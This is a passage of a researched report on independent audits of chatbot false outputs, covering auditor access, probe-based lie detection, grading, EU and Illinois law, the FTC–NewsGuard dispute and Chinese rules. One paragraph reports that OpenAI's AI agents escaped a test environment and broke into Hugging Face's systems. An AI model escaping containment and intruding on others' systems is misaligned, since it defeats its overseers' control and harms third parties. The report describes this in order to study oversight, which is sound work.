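| Retrieval records | Whether the chatbot fails because its search finds poor sources, in which case the rate may change as the web does |
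| Internal tests | Whether the company has left out worse results, and how long it has known about a weakness |
| The model and its settings | Whether the auditor tested the same version, with the same instructions, as the public uses |

Companies resist giving this access because it could expose trade secrets and private conversations. Logs are the most sensitive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, but an auditor does not always need to take copies. The auditor could send grading software to the company, watch it run on a random sample of logs, and keep only the totals. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as letting a few members of the audit team read certain material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

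An auditor may have to give up some freedom to get greater access. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the only outside investigation, sending three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor that uses only the public chatbot sees much less, but the company cannot edit its findings.

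### Access, data and compute

The paper by Goyal, Cen and Ho consists mainly of experiments on how much access an auditor needs. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied their access, data and compute. Access was how far into the audited model a probe could see, from the model's answers alone to the calculations in its successive internal layers. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the probe. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

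The probes had three tasks. In the second and third rows of the table, the scores measure how well a probe separated honest from dishonest responses. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Result from answers alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | More queries and a larger probe |
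| Detect that a developer had reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | About 0.5, whatever the data or compute | Access to internal layers |
| Detect that a language model's reply was a lie | Four open language models | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | Access to one internal layer, which added 0.13 on average |

In estimating the gap between groups, extra access usually reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs. In detecting lies, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave a better score (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without any (0.90), and 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. Deeper layers added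 almost nothing.

None of the experiments measured unintended factual errors, but the results suggest what an audit of false outputs would need. Like the gap between groups, a fail rate is an average over outputs, so measuring it is most like measuring that gap. An auditor who wants to confirm the 5 per cent claim should therefore probably ask for more questions and a larger budget before asking for access to the model's internals.

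A company could recognise an auditor's account and send its questions to a more careful version of the chatbot. The answers would look normal, and in the experiment a probe that used only the answers could not detect the substitution. An auditor who suspects this could test through ordinary accounts, so that the company would not know which users to treat differently. This might be a cheaper protection than access to the model.

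The lie detector is probably the least useful tool against false outputs. In training, a reply counted as a lie if the researchers had instructed the model to deceive and it wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. A chatbot that repeats a clinic's old leaflet hasn't been instructed to deceive, and it may have no better answer available. The detectors also performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, and for one kind it was near chance on two of the models. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the original lies.

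Many of the published figures show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with a single attempt should expect somewhat worse results. The first two tasks also used tiny models with five inputs each. The paper supports the claim that access requirements should depend on the question being audited more strongly than it supports any particular amount of access.

### Protection for outside testers

Auditors who use public products depend on companies not stopping them. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, with legal action. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it.

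These disputes did not involve chatbots, but AI companies have similar powers. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited users from extracting answers automatically. A reporter typing in 30 questions is unlikely to attract attention, but an auditor with 630 questions for each of ten chatbots would almost certainly use software. A company could then close the auditor's account before the audit was finished.

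Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, meaning rules that protect people who test AI systems in good faith. These would cover only auditors who follow established practices, and anyone who suffers real damage from a test should still have a remedy. To be useful for audits of false outputs, a safe harbour would have to prevent companies from suspending auditors' accounts as well as from suing them. The argument for protection is especially strong for these audits because the tests are harmless. Asking a chatbot whether a vaccine causes infertility puts nobody at risk, unlike trying to make it explain how to build a weapon.

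### Who checks the auditor

A dishonest or incompetent auditor can do more harm than no auditor at all, because its approval gives people a reason to stop checking. Raji and colleagues found that, in the industries they surveyed, every system in which a company chose and paid its third-party auditor had some form of accreditation. They recommend an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that would set standards and define the scope of audits. The board could also require auditors to rotate, prohibit them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline those who break the rules.

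Raji and colleagues also want audits to have a precise scope. An auditor can't do much with an instruction to find out whether a chatbot is truthful. A standard such as "repeats known falsehoods less than 5 per cent of the time" is much easier to test, but the auditor still needs a list of falsehoods, a rule for scoring mixed answers and a decision on whether leading questions count.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards the government would approve and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could test how well auditors detect false outputs by giving each candidate auditor the same few hundred chatbot answers, some with planted errors, and comparing the results.

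Accreditation could also exclude the people who have found many of the errors so far. Journalists, universities and small charities may not be able to afford it. Raji and colleagues criticise policies that recognise only a narrow set of auditors. Governments could avoid this by requiring accreditation only for audits with legal effect, and leaving everyone free to test chatbots and publish the results.

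Even a competent auditor may have to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state which of four AI Assurance Levels it reached, to show how much confidence its conclusions deserve. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. The table applies the levels to the 5 per cent claim.

| Level | General description | What an auditor could conclude about the claim |
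|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for advanced AI | The version tested was under 5 per cent on these questions, assuming that the company described it accurately |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | Logs and unpublished tests are consistent with the figure, and the company retests after each update |
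| 3 | Fewer assumptions, but not yet feasible | The auditor has independently checked most of what it took on trust at level 2 |
| 4 | Rules out significant deception by the company, but not yet feasible | The company did not give the auditor a more careful chatbot than the public gets |

The levels are useful because two auditors can report the same 4 per cent figure on very different grounds. They measure how far a company could have misled the auditor, but not the quality of the test. Even with complete access, an auditor who asked only 30 questions could not confirm the claim, and one who used outdated reference answers would confidently report the wrong figure.

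### Questions and graders

An auditor has to publish its criteria so that others can judge them, but a company that knows the exact test questions can prepare for them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A developer with a list of test claims could similarly block those claims and change nothing else.

An auditor should publish its grading rules before each round and its questions afterwards. Before the round, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Outsiders can then check the released questions against the fingerprint to confirm that the auditor did not drop inconvenient ones. The auditor should write new questions for every round, but keep a few old ones secret and reuse them to measure change over time.

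Different people can mark the same answer differently, so an audit should use at least two graders who work separately and don't know which chatbot wrote the answer. Suppose that two graders mark 100 answers. Both fail the same five, the first fails four more, and the second fails three others. They agree on 93 answers, which sounds excellent. But since both pass most answers, they would agree on about 84 by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

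kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.93 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The fail rate is 5 per cent if both graders have to fail an answer and 12 per cent if one is enough. An auditor who reported only one of these rates would hide that it depends on how seven disputed answers are counted.

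Large audits often use a language model as the grader, as Oumi's test of AI Overviews did. This is cheap, but a grader's mistakes distort low fail rates more than one might expect. If an AI grader catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly fails 3 per cent of good answers, the rate it reports is:

reported rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate)

An automated grader's mistakes could give a chatbot with a true fail rate of 4 per cent a reported rate of about 6.5 per cent, making it appear to miss the target. The auditor can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the grader is wrong, which requires people to mark a sample of the same answers. A random sample of 200 would contain only about eight real failures, too few to show how many the grader misses, so the auditor should add answers that are likely to be false. It should also avoid using a developer's model to grade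 that developer's chatbot, because language models can favour their own style of answer.

Before publication, the company should see the findings and have a chance to correct mistakes. An auditor would want to hear early about objections such as Google's complaint that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The danger is that a company will have too much influence over the audit. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its product, then controlled the audit's scope and handled the publicity through its own public relations staff. A company's reply should appear beside the findings, and the auditor should decide what to change.

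Finally, other people should be able to check the work. Chatbots change too quickly for anyone to reproduce an old result exactly, but an auditor can save every answer with the date, location, product and settings so that another team can mark the same answers again. That would have resolved part of the dispute between NewsGuard and the Harvard researchers. Saving the answers is also one of the easiest improvements to make, because it needs no cooperation from the company.

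### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to be audited at least once a year at their own expense. The requirement applies to services designated by the European Commission, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search has been designated since 2023.

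On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so no audit of ChatGPT under Article 37 has been due yet. The law firm Burges Salmon says this is the first such designation of an AI assistant and expects companies with similar products to study it closely.

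It's unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for some answers but not others. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover only the part that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, agree that the duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. But they point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function. If the chat function is excluded, the law would cover an answer that misreports a web page but might not cover the same falsehood from the model's training, and a user could hardly tell the difference.

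The act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce certain "systemic" risks, including harm to elections, public security, public health and fundamental rights. False answers do not count as such a risk in themselves. A chatbot that gave many people the wrong voting date would clearly be relevant, but one that named the wrong host city for peace talks probably would not be, unless such errors were common enough to affect public debate.

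The auditor also does not have to measure a fail rate, only to assess whether the company has met its obligations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for these audits, requires auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. Suppose OpenAI decided that ChatGPT could repeat false claims about elections in up to 20 per cent of test answers, and met that target. An auditor who accepted that this was enough to comply but thought the target too lax would give a verdict of "positive with comments". The company would pass, and the auditor's objection would appear only as a comment in the report.

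The rules on access are much stronger. Auditors can ask for any information they need, including personal data, and can inspect algorithms, use test environments and interview staff. The company may not influence their methods and should not choose a firm that sells it related services, but it still chooses the auditor, signs the contract and pays. For this reason, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* calls these audits "second-party audits" and asks who will audit the auditors.

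Another part of the act, Article 40, may produce better evidence about false outputs. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using the provision for approved researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to study how often people ask ChatGPT about elections and what share of those questions contain a false premise. OpenAI might object that such conversations are too private or belong to the chat function, and nobody has tested either argument yet.

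### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to capture only the most advanced models.

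According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. This is a narrower task than auditing AI models, which is how DLA Piper (2026) describes these audits. Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping human control.

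Ordinary false outputs fall outside this definition, however much harm they do. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine and 60 people were seriously injured, the number of injuries would be high enough, but the chatbot would have done none of the three things on the list. The law also prohibits false statements by developers, but only about catastrophic risk and their own safety procedures. A developer could publish an invented fail rate for its chatbot without breaching this law, although consumer protection law might apply.

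The Illinois rules could still serve as a model for other audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

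The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law creates no board to inspect the auditor's work. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may first remove trade secrets and material that affects security, and must explain these redactions as far as it can. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version, so a regulator who suspected an auditor had been too lenient might be unable to check.

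## Who decides what is false

An auditor with complete access, no conflict of interest and thousands of questions can still publish a misleading fail rate, because somebody has to choose the reference answers, and those may be wrong. A legal duty of accuracy, such as the one Wachter and colleagues propose, has the same problem.

OpenAI tried to limit SimpleQA to questions with a single, undisputed answer, but estimated that about 3 per cent of the test's reference answers were still faulty. A chatbot that made no errors would therefore appear to fail about 3 per cent of the time. That difference is minor for a chatbot that fails 40 per cent of the time, but serious for a developer that has promised to stay below 5 per cent. Reference answers about politics or medicine are probably harder to get right.

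### What an auditor can grade

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The government's reckless budget cut 4,000 nursing jobs, and waiting times rose as a result." An auditor can check the number of jobs cut against staffing records. Researchers may disagree about whether the cuts lengthened waiting times, because other things changed in the same year. Evidence can't settle whether the budget was reckless. An auditor would be making a political judgment by failing the sentence for the word "reckless", but could miss a wrong number by dismissing the whole sentence as opinion.

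| Kind of claim | Example | What an auditor can fairly grade |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The date of an election | Whether the answer matches the official record on the day of the test |
| Breaking news | Whether police have arrested a suspect | Whether the answer matches the best reports at that hour and makes clear what nobody has confirmed |
| Disputed science | Where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from | Whether the answer describes the evidence and the disagreement accurately |
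| Judgment presented as fact | A budget was "reckless" | The facts behind the judgment, and whether the answer makes clear whose judgment it is |

Breaking news can mislead auditors as well as chatbots. Two days after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, several large American news organisations reported an arrest that had not happened. An auditor who relied on those reports that afternoon would have marked a chatbot's correct answer as false. Auditors should therefore record the time of each answer and mark it again if the reports change.

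An auditor judging disputed science can be too certain or too even-handed. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after more scientists and officials had begun to take a laboratory origin seriously. An auditor who used Facebook's rule in March would have failed a chatbot for calling the question open. But a question is not open just because a few people dissent. Large studies in several countries have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, so a chatbot that presented the link as evenly debated would mislead its readers. An auditor could reasonably treat a question as open if specialists who have seen the same evidence still disagree in substantial numbers.

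An auditor can report contested questions separately from settled ones. Suppose a chatbot fails 12 of 100 questions, and eight of those failures are among 20 questions on disputed science. The overall fail rate is 12 per cent, but the rate on the 80 settled questions is 5 per cent. A reader who distrusts the auditor's view of the disputed science can still use the 5 per cent figure.

### Five possible judges

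Courts have the most thorough procedure. They hear both sides, test the evidence, give reasons and allow appeals. They are also slow and decide only the disputes that people bring to them. Even their rulings on facts can be poor reference answers, because those rulings depend heavily on which side has to prove what. Google could not prove that the publishers demanded payment twice, so the Munich court prohibited the claim, but this does not establish that the claim was false.

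Professional fact-checkers finish their checks within days and publish their sources, so anyone can retrace their steps. They also tend to agree on clear cases. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked and found only one real conflict. Lim, in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), found less agreement in the ambiguous middle of the rating scale. The main weakness is that fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so a list of accurate verdicts can still be lopsided if most of them concern one party.

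Expert panels are the best judges of disputed science because they can state how confident they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. An auditor could fail a chatbot for reporting a "very likely" finding as "certain" without judging the climate science itself. But experts can share a mistaken assumption. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

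A cross-partisan panel brings together people with opposing politics and treats a claim as false only if enough members on each side agree. This makes its verdicts hard to dismiss as one side's opinion. The members may not need to be specialists. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople matched fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another. However, either side can block a verdict. Polls after the 2020 US presidential election found that most Republicans doubted Joe Biden's victory, so a panel might have classed the result as disputed even though courts had rejected dozens of lawsuits challenging it.

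State agencies are the obvious authority on records they keep, such as polling dates, tax rates and drug recalls. They are much less reliable where the government has a political interest in the answer. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, the agency changed its website to describe that statement as not based on evidence. An auditor who copied reference answers from the site would have had to start marking chatbots wrong for saying that vaccines do not cause autism, although the research had not changed.

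No single judge is suitable for all four kinds of claim. An audit could sensibly use official records for dates and rules, fact-checkers for news, and expert panels for science. Cross-partisan panels would be more useful for checking how questions are chosen and worded than for voting on the answers. If a panel blocked a question, the audit would lose only that question, but if it blocked an answer, a fact would be treated as disputed.

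### The FTC and NewsGuard

Governments can also influence what counts as false by regulating the people who judge it. NewsGuard accuses the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, of doing this. The dispute concerns NewsGuard's ratings of news sites rather than its audits of chatbots. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners. Sites can comment before NewsGuard publishes their ratings. Advertisers buy the ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites.

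On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to 2018, including those on its methods, customers and finances. The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers by using shared lists of unsuitable sites. NewsGuard supplied 41,183 pages. In January 2026 it asked the FTC to cancel the order, and in February it sued.

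The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote the decision rejecting NewsGuard's petition, although NewsGuard's case depended largely on his motives. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he argues that competitors may not collude, whatever their reasons, and that NewsGuard was only one of 17 recipients with outstanding demands. Others received similar demands without having published the same ratings, so he reasons that the ratings cannot have been the cause. He adds that FTC staff had dropped most of the 31 requests after about ten meetings, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published.

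NewsGuard replies that the investigation punished it for its opinions, which the First Amendment protects. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. He had also complained that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. That second complaint is about the content of the ratings. NewsGuard also told the FTC that its legal costs had exceeded 28 per cent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

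Its strongest evidence is the wording of a separate FTC order on the advertising group Omnicom. In June 2025 the FTC let Omnicom buy a rival on condition that it did not steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, and others commented that this might not be enough. In September the FTC extended the definition of such viewpoints to cover "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and judgments about whether a publisher follows the professional rules of journalism. Ferguson points out that the order does not name NewsGuard and applies to any similar service.

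The FTC's concern about collusion is reasonable. If all the large agencies used one exclusion list, a site wrongly placed on it would have few other ways to attract major advertisers. But the Omnicom condition also covers an agreement between a single agency and a ratings company, so it restricts more than collusion between rivals. It also treats a judgment about whether news is true as a political viewpoint. If regulators applied the same reasoning to AI, developers might face an antitrust investigation for adopting a shared list of false claims, which would otherwise be a cheap way to reduce errors.

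NewsGuard's evidence of neutrality is weaker than its evidence about the FTC. In its petition, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that Fox News scores higher than the liberal channel MSNBC, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than the liberal *Daily Beast*. Neither a few chosen pairs nor complaints from both sides can show that thousands of ratings are fair. The left-leaning site Consortium News also sued over its rating and lost in March 2025. NewsGuard reports that the judge held the disputed statements to be "non-actionable expressions of opinion", which protects the ratings legally without establishing that they are correct. A better test would have graders with different politics score articles without seeing the publishers' names, then compare the scores.

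In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and withdrew its demand for information from NewsGuard as no longer necessary. The agencies may still consider viewpoints if a client tells them to, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. NewsGuard argued that the settlements worsened its position by cutting it off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to reapply. A court has since approved similar terms for Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders, according to the FTC.

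NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeals court judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. No court has yet decided whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard.

Other organisations have had more success challenging the FTC in court. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, left in place an order blocking an FTC demand to a left-leaning media watchdog. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge paused FTC investigations of two medical organisations that support gender-affirming care, finding that both were likely to prove retaliation. The medical cases suggest that expert panels on disputed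 science may need the same protection as journalists.

### Truth-seeking in federal purchasing

The White House made truthfulness a condition of selling language models to the government while the FTC was treating judgments about truth as viewpoints. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

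The first principle resembles what a good auditor would ask for. In the order, Trump complained that one model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, which anyone can check. But he also listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI, and researchers study and argue about both. A model that summarised that research accurately might satisfy the first principle and still appear to violate the second.

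In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires new contracts for language models to include both principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that breach the principles. For sensitive uses, agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign laws. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach.

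Vought's instructions do not set a maximum failure rate, supply reference answers or require an outside audit. This avoids an official list of truths but leaves each agency to decide what violates the principles. A vendor that cannot predict the decision has a reason to avoid answers that might annoy the administration in power, and it may sell the same model to the public. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

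So far, agencies seem to have applied the order mainly through contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in a letter in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft clause in March and rewrote it in June after industry objected (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)). Only the rules on unbiased AI became stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Jenner & Block warns that contractors would have to make sure that AI companies comply, though those companies may not know they are supporting a federal contract. A contractor could therefore lose a contract over an answer that only the AI company could change.

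### What the FTC has asked AI companies

The FTC has also begun to investigate AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

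The FTC is making these demands under its power over unfair and deceptive practices. As reported, they do not concern false outputs as such, but that power could still reach false outputs indirectly. If a company's own tests showed that its chatbot was much less accurate than advertised, the advertisement would be deceptive. The FTC took this approach in 2025 against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. The FTC said that the figure on general text was 53 per cent.

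The safest role for a state agency is probably to check a company's accuracy figure against a test whose answers nobody disputes, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The agency then does not have to rule on vaccines or elections, and the constitutional protection of a chatbot's answers is left largely untouched. But if a company publishes no accuracy figure, the agency has little to check.

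### Chinese rules and refusals

China has gone further than any Western country in holding companies responsible for what their models write. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and make the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Providers must take effective steps to make answers more accurate. When they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Nobody has to prove a personal loss, so the rules also cover falsehoods whose harm is spread across many people, which rarely reach Western courts.

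The same rules require content to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit anything that damages the country's image. The state therefore decides both who is responsible and which statements are acceptable. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of another set. The 5 per cent limit restricts general caution but not caution about forbidden subjects.

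NewsGuard's results from August 2026 fit this system. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, so the 53 per cent figure does not mean they repeated propaganda in half their answers.

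The audit cannot show that Western chatbots are more truthful in general, because it tested only falsehoods that help one government. A general comparison would also require testing the same 17 chatbots on false claims that flatter the United States or its allies. The result still matters outside China, since Western businesses are adopting Chinese models for their low prices. A business that runs such a model on its own computers may avoid the filters in the Chinese app, but the model could still refuse some questions because of its training.

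### Limits on capture

An auditor can favour one side through its choice of claims, even if every reference answer is correct. Suppose a chatbot repeats 10 per cent of the falsehoods popular on the left and 30 per cent of those popular on the right. An audit with 30 claims from the left and ten from the right would report a fail rate of 15 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it would report 25 per cent. Using equal numbers from each side would not be neutral either, because one side may be spreading more falsehoods at the time. The auditor should publish a separate fail rate for each side, and could draw the claims at random from a pool that groups with opposing politics have nominated.

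Auditors should publish each reference answer with its source, its date and the evidence that would change it. Anyone, including the developer, should be able to challenge an answer in public, and people who did not write it should judge the challenge. If the challenge succeeds, the auditor should recalculate every chatbot's score. These rules would also restrain an auditor whose funding gives it an interest in the result, because outsiders could recalculate the fail rate with their own answers.

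Governments need a stricter limit. A law can require and fund audits, and punish companies that falsify them, without letting a minister decide which answers are correct. Official records should settle only questions about the records themselves. When the government is a party to a dispute, such as one over who shelled a building, its statement is evidence, not a reference answer. In federal purchasing, a vendor accused of breaching the truth-seeking principle could ask an independent panel to review the answer before the agency ends the contract.

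Auditors also need protection that works quickly. The FTC dropped its demand to NewsGuard after eleven months, but by then the company had already paid for lawyers and produced the documents. A smaller auditor might have stopped publishing long before that. Courts could reduce this danger by reviewing such demands before the auditor has to comply. Using auditors in several countries would also help, since no single government could pressure them all.

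## Whether audits and liability reduce false outputs

Audits and lawsuits expose false outputs, but that does not always make a company's later answers more accurate. The company may improve the whole system, block only the exposed answer, or do nothing. The best-documented improvement followed a 2018 audit of face analysis, several years before ChatGPT's release.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

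That audit was Gender Shades, the study of gender classifiers that Mökander and colleagues cited. It named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) compared the audit's results with the three companies' performance in August 2018 on the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had left out.

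| Error rate in August 2018 | IBM, Microsoft and Megvii | Amazon | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than in the first audit | 31.4 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| Everyone | 5.7 to 8.3 points lower than in the first audit | 8.7 per cent | 6.6 per cent |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error fell by roughly as much as the total error that remained in the systems of Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. This suggests that being named made a difference. But Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The retest also used the original photographs, so it did not measure how much the systems improved on other faces.

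No similar comparison exists for chatbots. The BBC's results improved between its two rounds, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the publicity.

### What happened to the exposed answers

Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles on those claims. It listed 39 errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. In five of the six, a chatbot repeated an earlier mistake. For example, Grok still accepted as real a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, Grok made a new mistake. It stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

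Many of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. The answers may have improved without any change to the models, because their searches could now find a page that had not existed a few days earlier. This helps people who ask about the same picture, but not people who ask about a different fake.

After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed in its test with NewsGuard, Microsoft's search engine no longer showed AI summaries for them. Removing a false summary protects later readers from it but doesn't tell them what is true. Google, by contrast, said it had updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag.

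Google also removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver blood tests after the Guardian reported on them in January 2026. The overviews gave normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that severely unwell people could wrongly think their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments, according to The Independent. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that the removal covered only specific phrases. The Guardian found that a reworded search, "lft reference range", could still produce an overview. Several hours after the story appeared, the reworded searches no longer produced overviews, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search (Storyboard18).

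In 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Microsoft's Bing Chat on elections in Switzerland and two German states, and told Microsoft about some of the errors. According to DT Next, the probability of a false answer stayed constant during the study. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections* concluded that Microsoft seemed "unable or unwilling to fix the problem". Microsoft later said it had corrected some of the examples in the report, but that alone would not have made the chatbot more accurate on other questions.

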